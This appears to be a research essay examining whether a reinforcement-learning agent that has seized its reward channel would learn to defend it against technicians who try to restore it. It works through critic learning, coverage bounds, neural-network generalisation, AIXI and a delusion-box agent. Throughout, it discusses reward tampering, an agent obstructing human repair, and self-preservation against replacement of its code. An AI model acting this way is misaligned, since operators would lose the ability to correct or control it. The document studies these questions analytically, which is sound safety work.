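# Whether a learned critic values threats to a reward channel it has never seen fail

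## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. The reward reaches the agent through the reward channel, a physical or software path such as a sensor, a cable or a few lines of code. An agent that can act on its surroundings can sometimes also act on this channel and set its own reward. AI safety researchers disagree about what such an agent would do next, particularly whether it would defend its control of the channel against people who want to regain control.

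Suppose a laboratory robot earns reward for sorting parts, averaging 0.2 per step out of a possible 1. It opens the cabinet that houses its reward circuit and turns a dial. After that, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, whether it sorts parts or not. Thousands of steps later, a technician comes in to put the dial back. The robot could roll in front of the cabinet, lock the door, or carry on as before. What in the robot would make it prefer one of these to another?

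The seizure is the moment the agent gains control of the channel, and pinned reward is the constant maximum that follows. Interference is any outside event that would lower the pinned reward, such as a repair or a shutdown. A threat is a state from which interference may follow, here the technician in the doorway. Protective motivation is a preference, in the agent's own estimates, for actions that prevent interference. The definition refers to estimates because behaviour alone can mislead. A robot that happens to be standing in front of the cabinet obstructs the technician without any preference for doing so.

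### Reward, return and the critic

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that picks the action. The quantity it tries to maximize is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the rewards never end. A constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If the technician needs ten steps to reach the dial, and the reward then drops to 0.2 for good, the return from the moment the technician appears is only about 28. The visit therefore lowers the return by about 72. With γ at 0.5, the same visit would lower the return by less than 0.002 out of 2. Any case for protecting the channel thus depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

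The agent cannot observe its future return, so many methods learn a value function to estimate it. This learned function is the critic. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the two usual forms. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following that policy. Agents need the second form because state values alone do not show which state each action leads to. With Q, an agent can take the action with the highest value. Other designs use the critic's output to correct a separate actor, which chooses the actions. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), this arrangement underlies many deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

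Critics commonly learn by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate in the light of the next one. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes a prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and then changes the estimate by a small fraction η of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

If the step turned out better than the old estimate implied, δ is positive and V(s) rises, and if it turned out worse, V(s) falls. The agent can make this update before the episode ends because the estimate for s′ stands in for all later rewards.

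In the robot's case, the estimates climb after the seizure until they reach 100. The error is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0, so the critic stops changing. The action value of everything the robot has tried since the seizure also ends up at 100, because each action led to more pinned reward. The critic therefore values guarding the cabinet no more than sorting parts or spinning in circles.

One failure would change this. Suppose the technician turns the dial back, and the critic's estimate for the restored setting is 20, the value of a steady reward of 0.2. The error at that step is 0.2 + 0.99 × 20 − 100, or −80. With η at 0.1, the estimate for "technician's hand on the dial" drops from 100 to 92. If the robot seizes the channel again and the technician returns, the estimate for the state just before that one falls to about 99.2. Over repeated visits, the estimate for the doorway falls too.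 Failure experience is training data in which reward fell or stopped, as it does here. A false alarm is a visit in which the technician looks round and leaves. It produces no error, so the critic keeps assigning the doorway the same 100 as an empty room.

If no technician has ever come in, a critic that stores one number per state in a table still has the initial value the programmer set for that state. Large problems have too many states for a table, so agents use function approximation, usually a neural network that computes the value from features of the state. Because all states share the network's weights, an update in one state shifts the estimates for others, including states the agent has never visited. The network therefore also gives a value to the state where a technician comes in. That value could be high because the rest of the room looks the same as always, or low because something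 in the picture resembles a past setback.

A pinned reward also does not guarantee that the agent's data will be free of failures. Many agents explore, and Murphy describes the simplest scheme, in which the agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability. A robot that explores this way may one day knock the dial itself and learn something about dials from the fall in reward, but it would still have learned nothing about technicians.

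### Consulting a critic and planning with a world model

An agent that consults only a critic acts on the critic's estimates for the current state without working out what will happen. A planning agent also has a world model, learned or given, that predicts what follows from an action. Part of this model, the reward model, predicts the reward of an imagined state. In Murphy's account, a planning agent first learns how states follow from actions and what rewards they bring, then computes a policy from the model or searches ahead through possible futures. In practice, the learning and planning alternate.

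Textbooks illustrate the difference with a rat in a maze. The rat turns left or right twice and ends in one of four boxes, with rewards of 4, 0, 2 and 3. A rat that relies on stored action values has learned to head for the box with 4. The experimenter then places it in that box, where it finds a reward of only 1. Its stored values for the two turns don't change, because it made no turns this time, and it will have to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before they fall. A rat with a model of the maze updates only the reward in that box, and on its next run goes to the box with 3.

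For the robot, a sufficient model would contain the chain "technician reaches cabinet, dial goes back, reward drops to 0.2". A planner can assemble this chain from steps it learned on separate occasions and find that blocking the door prevents the drop in reward. But it must have learned each step, and a reward model fitted only to data from after the seizure has been trained on a reward of 1 in every state. Planning therefore leaves the question open, but makes it about the model instead of the critic. The two designs are also harder to separate in practice than in the maze, since many planners search only a few steps ahead and use a critic's estimate for everything beyond.

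### Where the question comes from

The dispute started from a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than hacking its reward function. He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Handelman (2018), in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*, repeated the remark in April 2018, so it dates from then or earlier. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents it as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI that turns the Earth, and later much of space, into paperclip factories and resists every attempt to divert it. According to the post, Bach's AI would foresee how laborious this is, alter itself until it no longer cared about paperclips, and then do the machine equivalent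 of drinking cocktails on a beach. The post also cites an earlier version of the idea in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a clever enough machine first considers whether it is easier to do its task or to get out of it.

The beach reading conflates several kinds of tampering. An AI could change what it wants, and it might well no longer want its old reward after that. It could corrupt its own forecasts, so that it predicts a secure future whatever is happening outside. Or it could take over the reward channel and leave its learning and choice of actions intact, as the robot with the dial did. That robot still pursues return, but the return now comes from a different source.

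The words "bother" and "harder" are also misleading, because an agent that maximizes return is not penalized for effort as such unless the reward includes a penalty for it. Discounting does favour the quick route to high reward, and to that extent Bach's remark is sensible as a claim about what the agent does first. It is much less useful as a claim about what the agent does afterwards. Once the reward is at its maximum, the robot can still lose 72 units when the technician walks in.

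People concerned with AI safety nonetheless took the idea behind the joke seriously. If an AI tampers with its reward channel as soon as it can, it has no further need to become more intelligent, so the ease of tampering would act as a safeguard. Research that makes rewards harder to tamper with would then remove that safeguard and might do harm. This argument assumes the AI is harmless once it has seized the channel. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI safety, objected that the AI would more likely be motivated to protect itself and its hacked signal from others, including its own operators.

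The objection is hard to reject for an agent that calculates its return correctly, if γ is high enough and the agent has some means of defence. An undisturbed room is worth 100 and a room with a technician in it is worth 28, so an action that gets the technician out is worth taking. We can therefore assume that an optimal agent would protect the channel. A trained agent has only its estimates, and it may have learned all of them while nothing was going wrong. Would it know to protect the channel?

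### Three candidate sources of protective motivation

Earlier experience is the most obvious candidate. Before the seizure, the robot may have seen technicians switch things off, and may have lost reward when they did. In any case, it must have spent some time on ordinary reward, or it would have had no reward channel to seize. But the critic may accurately estimate the value of that original setting as 20 and still assign 100 to the technician in the doorway. Temporal-difference learning passes value back only along transitions in the data, and no recorded transition leads from the technician in the doorway to the original setting.

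A fair test would give two agents identical data from after the seizure, but give only one of them data on earlier failures caused by technicians. If only that agent protects its channel, the motivation came from experience. Forgetting would also provide evidence, because many agents store old observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer and keep learning from them. If an agent's preference for protecting its channel fades once the old failures drop out of the buffer, the preference probably depended on them.

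Generalization is a second possibility. The network has never seen this threat, but its estimate for the technician is low because the technician resembles other things that it has learned went badly. The estimate should then vary with the resemblance, and it should change if the network or its input features change while the data stay fixed. The network should also make mistakes, such as giving a low estimate for a harmless visitor in the same overalls. The necessary control is a new but irrelevant object, such as a chair. If the chair lowers the estimate as much as the technician does, the agent is reacting to novelty, and the result is not evidence about how it values threats.

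An explicit world model would produce different behavior. A robot that plans with one should protect the channel in cases where a critic trained on the same data does not, and it should stop when the experimenter turns planning off. How far ahead it plans should also matter, because a robot that plans five steps ahead, with no useful critic to estimate value beyond them, cannot foresee a loss ten steps away. Perhaps the strongest evidence would be a quick response to information acquired elsewhere, as with the rat in the goal box. For example, the experimenter could show the robot, in another room, that a screwdriver turns such dials back. If the robot then blocks the door at the technician's next visit, without having lost any reward in between, stored values are an unlikely explanation.

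These sources can combine. A planner may have learned its model from earlier failures, and the model may generalize from one tool to another. An experiment that varies only one source can show that it made a difference in that setting, but not that an agent needs it.

### Avoiding a threat and removing it

Even a critic that estimates the danger correctly may not produce any defence. Suppose the robot has been repaired several times and its estimate for the technician in the doorway has fallen to 28. It will now prefer states with no technician nearby and choose routes that lead to them, which is avoidance. Defence means preventing the interference, and it requires different values for actions within the threatening state, about 100 for blocking the door and 28 for waiting. If the robot has only ever waited, it has learned the 28 but has no data on blocking. To value blocking correctly, it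 would need to have blocked a technician once, by chance or exploration, and kept its reward, or to have a model that predicts this result.

This difference cannot show in many test environments because the danger is a place, such as a cliff edge or a trap in a grid of squares, and an agent that stays away from it also prevents the loss. The technician, however, comes to the cabinet whether or not the robot is there. A robot that only avoids technicians may roll into the next room, where its critic's estimate goes back up to 100, while the technician turns the dial undisturbed. An experiment on defence therefore has to let the agent either leave or stop the interference, and has to ensure that leaving does not save the reward.

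## What theory says a critic can learn from data without failure

The robot in the laboratory has turned its reward dial to the maximum, and no technician has come in since. The laboratory could be one of two kinds. In the first, technicians who come in read a meter and leave. In the second, half of them cut off the reward for good. Until someone comes in, the robot has the same observations, actions and rewards in both. A learning algorithm computes the critic from these data, the initial weights, the architecture and any random numbers it draws. If all of these match, the critic is the same in both laboratories and gives the same estimate for a technician in the doorway.

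This estimate must be wrong in at least one laboratory. In the example worked out below, ignoring a technician is worth 10 in the harmless laboratory and 5.5 in the other, so any single estimate is off by at least 2.25 in one of them. More data of the same kind would not help, because a long period without visits is no evidence about what a technician does. It is some evidence about how often technicians come, since a robot that gets one visit per thousand steps on average has about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 steps.

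The argument does not settle whether the robot will defend the channel. It shows only that if two robots with the same pinned data rate technicians differently, the difference must come from their initial values, their architecture, chance or what they learned before the seizure. These are also the places to look for the cause of any protective motivation found in such a robot.

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives a small example with the same logic. State A leads to state B and gives no reward. B leads back to itself and gives an unknown reward at every step. The data contain only the step from A to B, so the learner cannot work out the value of either state, even with infinitely many copies of that step. In a second version, A has two actions that lead to different states, each with its own unknown reward. If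 rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, each action's value could be anywhere from 0 to 9, regardless of the other's, so the learner has no basis for choosing. The robot is in a slightly better position because its quiet room leads back to itself, so the robot can learn that room's value.

The value of a state also depends on what the agent will do there, which creates a second ambiguity. *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* (Luo, Xu and Ma, 2019) describes it for critics that learn from an expert's demonstrations. Any rule for behaviour in states the expert never reaches fits the demonstrations equally well, so the expert's value function isn't uniquely defined in those states. Similarly, in the harmful laboratory, the technician's arrival has a value of 10 if the robot will guard the cabinet and 5.5 if it won't.

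### Coverage conditions

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset without further trials, has a formal version of this problem. An offline learner cannot explore, so theorists instead assume that the data cover enough of the environment, as *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure coverage by comparing two frequencies. One is how often a policy π would visit each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. The other is how often that pair occurs in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

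C = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

Under further assumptions about the critic, the bound on the error in the policy's estimated return grows with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of recorded steps. A policy with four times the C therefore needs four times as much data to guarantee the same accuracy. If the policy would ever visit a state-action pair that the data lack, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. This applies to any policy under which the robot would eventually meet a technician, because its data include no such meeting.

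Coverage applies to actions as well as states, so a robot that sorted parts through a thousand visits still has no coverage of guarding.

According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), an algorithm that competes with an optimal policy needs data only on the states and actions that this policy visits. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) with proving that if the coefficient for the optimal policy is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. In the robot's case, that policy is whatever the robot did while nobody came.

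These results describe the worst case and do not predict that the robot will fail. A robot with lucky initial values might guard the cabinet perfectly from the first visit. A robot that is still running also keeps collecting data, and will record the technician who eventually comes. New data help greatly with ordinary mistakes, because the agent can try something, lose a little reward and correct its estimate. But a technician who succeeds may also lock the cabinet, and the robot then has no pinned reward left to protect.

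### A critic with one entry per action

Let γ be 0.9 and the pinned reward 1. The quiet state, in which nobody is there, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the threat state a technician has come in, and the robot can guard the cabinet or ignore the visitor. Either action pays 1 on that step. Guarding always leads back to the quiet state, and ignoring leads there half the time and otherwise to a state with zero reward forever. The true values are therefore

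guard: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

ignore: 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 5.5

A tabular critic that has never visited the threat state still has its initial entries there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves a general theorem about such entries for Q-learning, the temporal-difference method that updates each action value towards the reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state. If Q-learning keeps sampling from a fixed dataset, it converges to the correct values for an altered environment, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial entry. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same construction. The robot's critic therefore values guarding and ignoring at whatever numbers the programmer initially put in the table for them.

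| State of the critic | Guard | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 5.5 |
| No visits, entries began at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No visits, entries began at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Began at 0, one false alarm while ignoring | 0 | 1 |
| Began at 0, one visit while guarding | 1 | 0 |

If the entries are 0, the threat scores far below a quiet room worth 10, but the two actions tie. If the entries are 10, the threat scores the same as the quiet room. If the programmer fills the table with random numbers, about half of all such robots will prefer guarding, so one robot that guards is very weak evidence that it learned to guard.

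The last two rows of the table show what happens after the first visit. Suppose both entries are 0, the robot breaks the tie at random and ignores the technician, and the technician leaves. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for ignoring moves from 0 to 1, a tenth of the way to 10. That entry is now the higher of the two, so a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will ignore the next technician as well. If it had guarded on the first visit, it would keep guarding and never find out what ignoring leads to. The same could happen in the harmless laboratory. A robot can therefore acquire a permanent habit of guarding from one random choice, and an observer who saw only its later behaviour would probably take the habit for protective motivation. It is protective motivation by the definition used here, because the robot's estimates favour guarding, but it has nothing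 to do with what technicians do.

Starting the entries at 10 causes a different problem, because the zero-reward state also starts at 10. When the technician cuts off the reward for the first time, the error on the step into that state is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, so the entry for ignoring does not change. The robot then gets no reward, and the entry for the zero-reward state falls by 1% per step. The entry for ignoring can fall only after that entry has fallen, and only if the algorithm replays the old step from memory, because the robot will not get another visit.

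Random entries can even make a threat attractive. Suppose the entries are 12 for guarding and 8 for ignoring. Q-learning rates a state by its best action, so it values the threat at 12, which is more than the quiet room. A robot that could summon a technician would then have a reason to do so. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that taking the maximum turns random errors into persistent overestimates. An agent that can act on an overestimate will usually discover the mistake, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset never does because it can't test its estimates.

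### A linear critic and the effect of false alarms

A linear critic multiplies each feature of a state by a weight and adds up the results. Let the quiet state have features (1, 0) and the threat state (1, 1). The first feature stands for the room, and the second switches on when a technician is in it. The quiet state is then worth w₁ and the threat w₁ + w₂. In the update rule, which Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, analyse, each weight changes in proportion to its own feature:

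w ← w + ηδx(s)

In the quiet state, the error δ is 1 + 0.9w₁ − w₁, or 1 − 0.1w₁, so the first weight rises to 10 and stops. The second feature is always 0, so the second weight never changes. If the second weight began at 0, the critic values the threat at 10, the same as an empty room. If earlier learning left it at −4, the critic values the threat at 6.

The weight of −4 could come from experience before the seizure. Suppose ordinary work then gave a reward of 0.5 per step, so the quiet room was worth 5, and technicians disrupted the work so badly that their arrival was worth only 1. The weights would be 5 for the quiet room and −4 for technicians. After the seizure, the first weight rises to 10, but the second stays at −4 however many quiet steps follow. The robot therefore still has a low estimate for technicians, even though it has never seen them do harm in its new situation.

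However, the size of the estimated loss depends on the critic's features. Before the seizure, a technician's arrival cut the robot's expected return by 4, or four fifths. Afterwards the critic still subtracts 4, which is now only two fifths, although the robot has more to lose. The resulting estimate of 6 is close to the true value of ignoring, 5.5, but only by coincidence. A critic whose features scaled the loss in proportion to the expected return would estimate 2.

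Wang and Zhang study the general case in which features are redundant on the states the agent visits, as the second feature is here. Many weight settings then fit the data equally well, including every pair (10, w₂) in this example. They prove that the weights still converge to a bounded set, and that all solutions in the set assign the same values to essentially every visited state. In the idealized, continuous version of the algorithm, the starting weights determine which solution it reaches. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) reports convergence to a set in a simulation with 15 states and five features, only three of which were independent. The guarantee of agreement does not cover the threat, because the agent has not visited that state.

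False alarms change the second weight. Start from weights of 10 and −4, with a learning rate of 0.1, and let a technician come in and leave again without touching anything. The visit produces two updates:

- Arrival. The room goes from a state worth 10 to one worth 6, and the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 10 = −3.6. Only the first feature is on, so the first weight drops to 9.64.
- Departure. The room goes back to quiet, and the error is now about +4.04. Both features are on, so the first weight rises to about 10.04 and the second to about −3.6.

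Quiet steps afterwards bring the first weight back to 10. Each further false alarm removes about a tenth of the remaining second weight, so after seven visits it is about −1.9 and the threat's estimated value is about 8.1. In the long run the second weight returns to 0. This change corrects the estimate in the harmless laboratory, but in the harmful one it reflects only a run of luck. Short runs are not very unusual, since a robot that ignores three technicians there has a one in eight chance of three false alarms.

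The −4 fades even without visits to the room if the algorithm uses weight decay, a common precaution that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The pinned reward keeps restoring the first weight, but nothing restores the second.

For linear critics, Jiang and Xie describe a weaker coverage condition, in which the data must contain every direction in feature space that the policy uses, but not every state. Pinned data still fail this condition because they lack the direction of the second feature. If the robot's sensors could not distinguish a technician from an empty room, however, both would have features (1, 0). The data would then cover the technician, and the critic would assign the threat a value of 10. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), coverage of features can leave a problem with two states unsolvable even with infinite data. The example by Amortila and colleagues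 is of this kind, since its two states differ only in the size of a single feature. Overlapping features are enough for the critic to produce a value for an unseen state, but that value is correct only if further assumptions hold, in particular that the critic can represent every update target.

### Which action leads out of the threat

Even if the critic rates the threat at 6, the robot has no reason to guard unless it can also tell that guarding leads back to the quiet room.

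A robot can defend its reward channel without its critic giving the threat state a low value. If the robot always guards successfully, it returns to the quiet room every time, so the true value of the threat state for this robot is 10. On each visit, its critic gets the same rewards as it would in a false alarm, and the second weight moves towards 0 in the same way. An experimenter who monitored only state values would conclude that the robot had stopped minding technicians, even though it defended the channel on every visit. The relevant measure is the difference in value between guarding and ignoring within the threat state, and the true difference is 4.5.

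A linear critic can estimate action values if it has features for actions. Suppose a third feature switches on whenever the robot guards. In the quiet room, guarding brings the same pinned reward as any other action, so this feature's weight settles at 0, and in the threat state guarding and ignoring both have an estimated value of 6. To separate them, the critic needs a fourth feature that switches on when the robot guards while a technician is present. Pinned data never change this feature's weight, so the robot may practise guarding an empty room thousands of times without learning anything about guarding it from someone.

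A separate actor uses the critic's errors to adjust its choice of actions. Suppose the robot guards, and the room goes from a threat state valued at 6 to a quiet state valued at 10. The error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 4, and the actor becomes more likely to guard next time. If the robot spins in a circle instead and the technician leaves anyway, the error is also 4, and the actor becomes more likely to spin. The threat state's low value makes the robot learn quickly from its first escape, whether or not its action caused the escape.

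A model that predicts one step ahead would be enough to break the tie. If the robot can predict that guarding leads to the quiet room and that ignoring the technician leaves the technician there, it can compare 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for guarding with 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 for ignoring, and it guards. Luo and colleagues combine a critic with a model in this way. Their critic gives lower values to states further from the demonstrations, and their method uses a learned model of the environment to choose the action whose predicted next state has the highest value. Their theorem assumes that the model is accurate near the demonstrations and that some action close to the demonstrated one leads back towards them. They exclude cases such as a robot that has already fallen off a cliff.

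Their reason for assigning low values does not transfer well to a robot with pinned reward. An expert chooses where to go, so if a nearby state were good, the expert would probably have visited it. The robot's record lacks technicians because none came, not because the robot avoided them. A rule that lowers the value of everything unfamiliar, as pessimistic algorithms do, could still make the robot wary of technicians, but it would make the robot equally wary of harmless unfamiliar things, such as a new chair.

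### How a low value spreads backwards

In temporal-difference learning, a critic updates its value for each state using its estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. This can lower the value of a threat without any fall in reward, if the threat leads to a state to which the critic already assigns a low value.

Suppose that before the seizure, a hand on the dial usually meant the end of reward, and the critic's estimate for that state is 1. Its estimates for the doorway and the quiet room are both 10. After the seizure, a technician comes in and reaches for the dial, but a phone call interrupts and the technician leaves. The reward is 1 at every step, but the step from the doorway to the hand on the dial gives an error of 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 10 = −8.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the doorway falls from 10 to 9.19.

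The same visit also raises the estimate for the hand on the dial, the source of the doorway's low value, from 1 to 1.9, because this time the technician leaves and nothing bad follows. If such near misses continue and the quiet room stays at 10, the doorway's value keeps falling until the tenth visit, when it is about 6.9, and then climbs back towards 10 as the estimate for the hand on the dial recovers. An experimenter who tested the robot after five near misses and again after fifty would draw opposite conclusions about their effect. If the algorithm keeps replaying the old failures, both the hand on the dial and the doorway keep low values.

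Bootstrapping spreads arbitrary initial values in the same way. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a chain of states in which the data contain only action a. The policy being evaluated takes the untried action b in the third state. The entry for b is never updated, so it keeps its random initial value, which then feeds into the entries for the first two states. With the paper's discount factor of 0.7, an error of 1 in the entry for b becomes 0.7 one state earlier and 0.49 two states earlier. The temporal-difference error on the recorded data is nevertheless zero, so a critic can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about states it has visited.

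Suppose the robot's record ends just as a technician comes in through a door the robot had left open. The entries for guarding and ignoring are still 0, so the value of leaving the door open becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, compared with 10 for keeping it shut. The robot now shuts the door, which prevents interference. Its estimates really do favor shutting the door, but only because the programmer set the initial entries to 0. With initial entries of 10, leaving the door open would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as keeping it shut, and the robot would have no preference.

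### What changes with neural networks

An update at one state can also shift a network's values for other states, by an amount that depends on the neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′). *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) uses this kernel to analyse Q-learning. The kernel measures how similarly the network's outputs at two inputs depend on its weights. It is the dot product of the outputs' gradients, which list how much each output changes when each weight changes. To a first approximation, an error δ at input x changes the value at another input x′ by ηk(x, x′)δ, where η is the learning rate. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single update can significantly change the value of an action outside the data if the kernel between that action and the updated input is large.

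For the linear critic, the kernel is the dot product of the two states' features, which is 1 for the quiet room and the threat. This is why, in the example above, the threat's value rose from 1 to 6 as the quiet room's rose from 5 to 10, even though the threat's own weight did not change.

The shifts can be small in practice. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) tracked the value of one action in one state during training. The average change per step was −0.0003 when that pair was not in the training batch, compared with changes of about 0.07 and 0.10 in size when it was. But larger movements in opposite directions could cancel out in that average, and this was one action in a small problem. Large errors should cause larger shifts. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and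 Farnadi, 2026) reviews work by Lyle and colleagues (2022), who argue that values at new observations depend strongly on the training data, and that removing large temporal-difference errors can interfere considerably with other estimates. The robot's largest errors probably come just after the seizure, when the reward jumps, so we might expect its estimate for technicians to move most then, when no technician is around.

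For extremely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues derive the value of an unseen input after training is complete. If the data consist of one quiet state that leads back to itself, their formula reduces to

V(threat) = V₀(threat) + ρ × (10 − V₀(quiet))

Here V₀ is the value before training on the pinned data, and ρ is the kernel between threat and quiet divided by the kernel of quiet with itself. Training changes the threat's value by ρ times the change in the quiet state's value. In the linear example, ρ is 1, so the threat's value ends at 1 + 1 × (10 − 5) = 6. If ρ is 0.5, it ends at 3.5, and the gap between the threat and the quiet state grows from 4 to 6.5, even though the critic has no experience of technicians.

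A new network whose outputs start near 0 gives the threat a value of about 10ρ, where ρ is the threat's similarity to the recorded data. A technician who looks much like the empty room might get 9, and one who looks very different might get 2. The low value would resemble fear, but it depends only on similarity. The same applies to actions. If guarding in the threat state resembles the recorded behaviour slightly more than ignoring does, say with ρ at 0.9 and 0.8, the critic gives guarding a value of 9 and ignoring a value of 8. A different camera angle might reverse the order.

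The formula holds only if the kernel stays constant during training. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that it does in the limit of infinite width, even when the algorithm switches from one batch of data to another, as it would at the seizure. They add that the choice and order of batches still strongly influence the final network, so two robots with the same experiences in a different order could rate technicians differently. Real networks have finite width and change their internal features as they learn, so their kernels change too, and they can lose what they learned earlier.

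Networks that start from different random weights will also disagree about a threat that none of them has seen, and an agent can use their disagreement as a sign that its data don't cover the situation. Zanger and colleagues tested this on a grid task in which an agent must open a door of a given colour. The data came from a policy that was expert except in certain cases, such as doors on the north wall, and each agent could reject some tasks in advance. On the smallest grid, an agent that rejected tasks at random averaged a return of 5.50, whereas one that used the disagreement among 35 networks averaged 10.58. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether something unfamiliar would raise or lower the reward, and it could be just as large for a technician who had come to increase the reward as for a threat.

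Some evidence suggests a different default on very unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs. The outputs tended to approach the best constant prediction, the single answer that would give the lowest average error on the training data. In their analysis, unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms dominate the output. They found exceptions, such as images altered to mislead the network. They also studied supervised learning, in which the targets do not depend on the network's own estimates.

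If critics behave the same way, a critic will probably have little motivation to protect the channel after a long seizure. Once learning has settled, every target in the pinned data is 10, so the best constant is 10, and the stranger a technician looks, the closer the critic's estimate gets to its estimate for an empty room. In a comparable experiment by Kang and colleagues, a network predicted the rewards for naming a label (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) and for abstaining (0). With ten equally common labels, most of the training rewards for naming any one label were penalties and the average was −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain when it sees something strange.

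A robot that still trains on some data from before the seizure would be in between. If half its targets are 10 and half are 2 (the value of ordinary work at 0.2 per step), the constant that minimizes squared error is 6. The robot would then rate a technician well below the quiet room, but it would also give 6 to any other sufficiently strange sight, and to both guarding and ignoring.

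## What theory says about ideal agents with a world model

A critic gives the technician in the doorway a single value, and after training on pinned data that value is wrong in at least one of the two laboratories. An agent with a world model can instead treat both laboratories as hypotheses. If it gives each a probability of 1/2 and γ is 0.9, ignoring the technician is worth 7.75, the average of 10 in one laboratory and 5.5 in the other, while guarding is worth 10 in both. The agent therefore guards, although its data contain no failure. The probability of 1/2 must come from somewhere other than those data.

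### AIXI

AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the usual model for such questions. It combines a very broad set of hypotheses with exhaustive planning.

The hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. AIXI gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program, so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. After each step it multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment gave to what actually happened, and rescales. Its forecast is the weighted average

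ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w_ν(h) ν(e | h, a)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is an action, e is the next observation and reward, ν runs over the environments, and w_ν(h) is the weight of ν given h. AIXI plans by working through every action, every observation that could follow, and its own best response to each. It then takes the action with the highest expected return.

No computer could run this procedure. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) still defend using such agents, because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that guarantee helps in working out the limits of computable agents.

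Two of AIXI's hypotheses could describe laboratories that are identical except that what technicians do is harmless in one and harmful in the other. Until a technician comes in, both hypotheses predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the program for the harmful laboratory is 20 bits longer, that laboratory starts out about a million times less probable than the harmless one, and it remains so after a billion steps without a technician. Program length depends on the programming language, so a different language could make the harmful laboratory the simpler of the two.

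AIXI therefore learns no more from uneventful data about technicians than a critic does, but it has other advantages. It never discards old experience, so a technician who disrupted the work before the seizure still counts as evidence. Like any planner, it can also combine facts from different occasions. It takes its remaining uncertainty into account when choosing an action, whereas a critic reduces that uncertainty to a single number.

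### An agent that can delude itself and die

Ring and Orseau gave an agent of this type a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent that changes observations in whatever way the agent specifies. A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1. They calculate that it will do so, at the latest, once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For a robot that expects an average reward of 0.2 from sorting parts, this threshold is about 0.56.

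At this stage the agent has nothing to protect, because it cannot die and Ring and Orseau assume that the rest of the environment cannot access the program in the box. In their second set-up, the agent's code is part of the environment, which can overwrite it. They analyse a case with only one possible replacement, a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action, makes the box output 0 and keeps itself in place.

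They compare the reinforcement learner with a survival agent, whose only task is to keep its original code. While the reinforcement learner's code is intact, it sets the box to 1 and receives the maximum reward. Once the simpleton replaces that code, the reward is 0. Both agents give equal weight to every reward up to the same fixed horizon. The best plan for collecting reward is therefore also the best plan for preserving the original code.

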